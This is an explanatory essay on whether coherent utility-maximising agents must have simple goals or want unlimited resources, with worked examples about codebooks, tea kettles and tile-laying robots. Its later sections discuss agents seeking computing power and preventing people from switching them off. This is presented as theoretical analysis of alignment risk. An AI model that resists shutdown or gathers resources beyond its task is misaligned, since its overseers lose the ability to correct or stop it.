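Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* shows that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing the expected description length of the world's state under a model determined by the utility function. This can sound like a proof that coherent agents have simple goals, but the result doesn't require the utility function itself to have a short description.

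Suppose you record an agent's dinners in binary, giving short codes to the dishes it likes and long codes to the ones it doesn't.

| Dish | Utility | Code | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Soup | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Trifle | 1 | 110 | 3 |
| Stew | 1 | 111 | 3 |

Each length is 4 minus the utility, so raising expected utility by one shortens the expected record by one bit. If the agent gets curry every night, the record takes one bit a night. If it picked dishes evenly at random, the record would average 2.25 bits a night.

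The same construction works for any utility function over a finite set of outcomes. Give each outcome x the probability q(x) = 2^u(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all the outcomes. An ideal code based on these probabilities uses −log₂ q(x) bits for x, which equals log₂ Z − u(x). Since log₂ Z is fixed, maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the expected length of the record. (In general the lengths aren't whole numbers, so a real code may need slightly more bits.)

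But you also need the codebook to read the record, and the agent's choices don't shorten the codebook. For a hundred dishes in an arbitrary order, it still has to contain the 525 bits needed to specify that order.

You can sometimes describe the world an agent produces without knowing much about what it wants. If an agent with 100 dishes to choose from eats curry for a thousand nights, "curry, a thousand times" fully describes the outcome, but you'd learn how it ranks the other 99 dishes only when the curry ran out. Wentworth's result shows that the agent makes the world resemble some model, but that model can be arbitrarily complicated.

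### Whether complicated values would survive

People sometimes expect an agent to lose its complicated values as it becomes more coherent, until only one simple goal remains. Some forum posts on AI alignment describe a related idea, "strong coherence", in which an agent's decisions approximately maximise a single fixed utility function over states of the world. The posts contrast this with people and animals, whose values influence them differently in different contexts.

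Even strong coherence doesn't require a simple function, since a single fixed function can have a million arbitrary values. An agent can also be coherent in the ordinary sense while its values depend on context. Grace's example is an agent that values a red ball at 15 blue balls on Tuesdays and 10 on other days. This agent is coherent, so it has no obvious reason of its own to change.

An agent's makers might have a reason to change its preferences. If you wouldn't pay $13 for a red ball, and your assistant buys you one for $15 because it's Tuesday, the two of you together have wasted money. But this is a reason to bring the assistant's values closer to yours, which may be complicated too.

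Dropping a value can cause waste. Suppose the hospital administrator weighs his hundred categories of patient differently from one project to the next. He can correct this by using the same weights for every project, and still care about every category. If he instead ignored elderly patients to simplify his goals, he might leave their vaccine in the fridge, which is a waste by his original values.

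He might still simplify his values, but the reason would be that he has too little time to think about a hundred categories, or that his board wants a policy that fits on one page.

### Whether a coherent agent wants unlimited resources

Coherence also doesn't require an agent to want as much money, energy or computing power as it can get. Tests of spending may suggest that it does, but in those tests the tester assumes that the agent wants more of something. Someone can coherently prefer owning ten things to owning a thousand, and giving her the other 990 would make her worse off.

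Wanting only a limited amount of something doesn't guarantee modest behaviour. Suppose an agent wants one cup of tea by five o'clock and nothing else. Its kettle has a 1% chance of failing. A second kettle, which fails independently, raises the chance of tea from 99% to 99.99%, and a third raises it to 99.9999%. If kettles are free, the agent will always take another, because each one makes the cup of tea more likely.

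A small penalty for each extra kettle is enough to stop the agent from accumulating them indefinitely. Suppose tea has a utility of 1 and each extra kettle lowers utility by 0.001, perhaps because it clutters the kitchen. The second kettle adds 0.0099 before this penalty, so it is worth having. The third adds only about 0.0001, so the agent doesn't buy it. The agent is coherent whether or not it minds clutter.

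To predict that an agent will gather resources without limit, you therefore need to know that more resources would keep helping it, and that it has no strong enough reason to do without them. This may be true of many agents. Fernandez expects most systems best treated as maximisers to seek computing power and avoid being switched off, because that is what we'd do if we had their goals. Grace thinks competition probably favours agents that value the resources they need to survive. These are reasonable predictions about agents' likely goals, but neither follows from coherence.

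### Complicated goals can still be harmful

An agent with a complicated goal can still be dangerous, as Fernandez's example shows. The agent in the example wants the world to match one extremely detailed description. Its goal might take billions of bits to write down, but it would still have reason to get more computing power, learn about its surroundings and stop anyone from switching it off too early.

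The twitching robot could have an equally long utility function and be quite harmless. The potential for harm here depends on whether the agent's goal is about its own movements or about the world around it.

| | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|
| About its own movements | Twitch at every step | Twitch or rest in an order fixed by a million coin tosses |
| About the world | Cover the ground with white tiles | Cover the ground with tiles in a pattern fixed by a million coin tosses |

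The robots in the top row need only a working motor. Both robots in the bottom row need tiles, land and time, and both have a reason to move you if you're in the way. The robot with the complicated pattern may be harder to bargain with, because you can't offer it a patch of ground without first checking which tiles it wants there.
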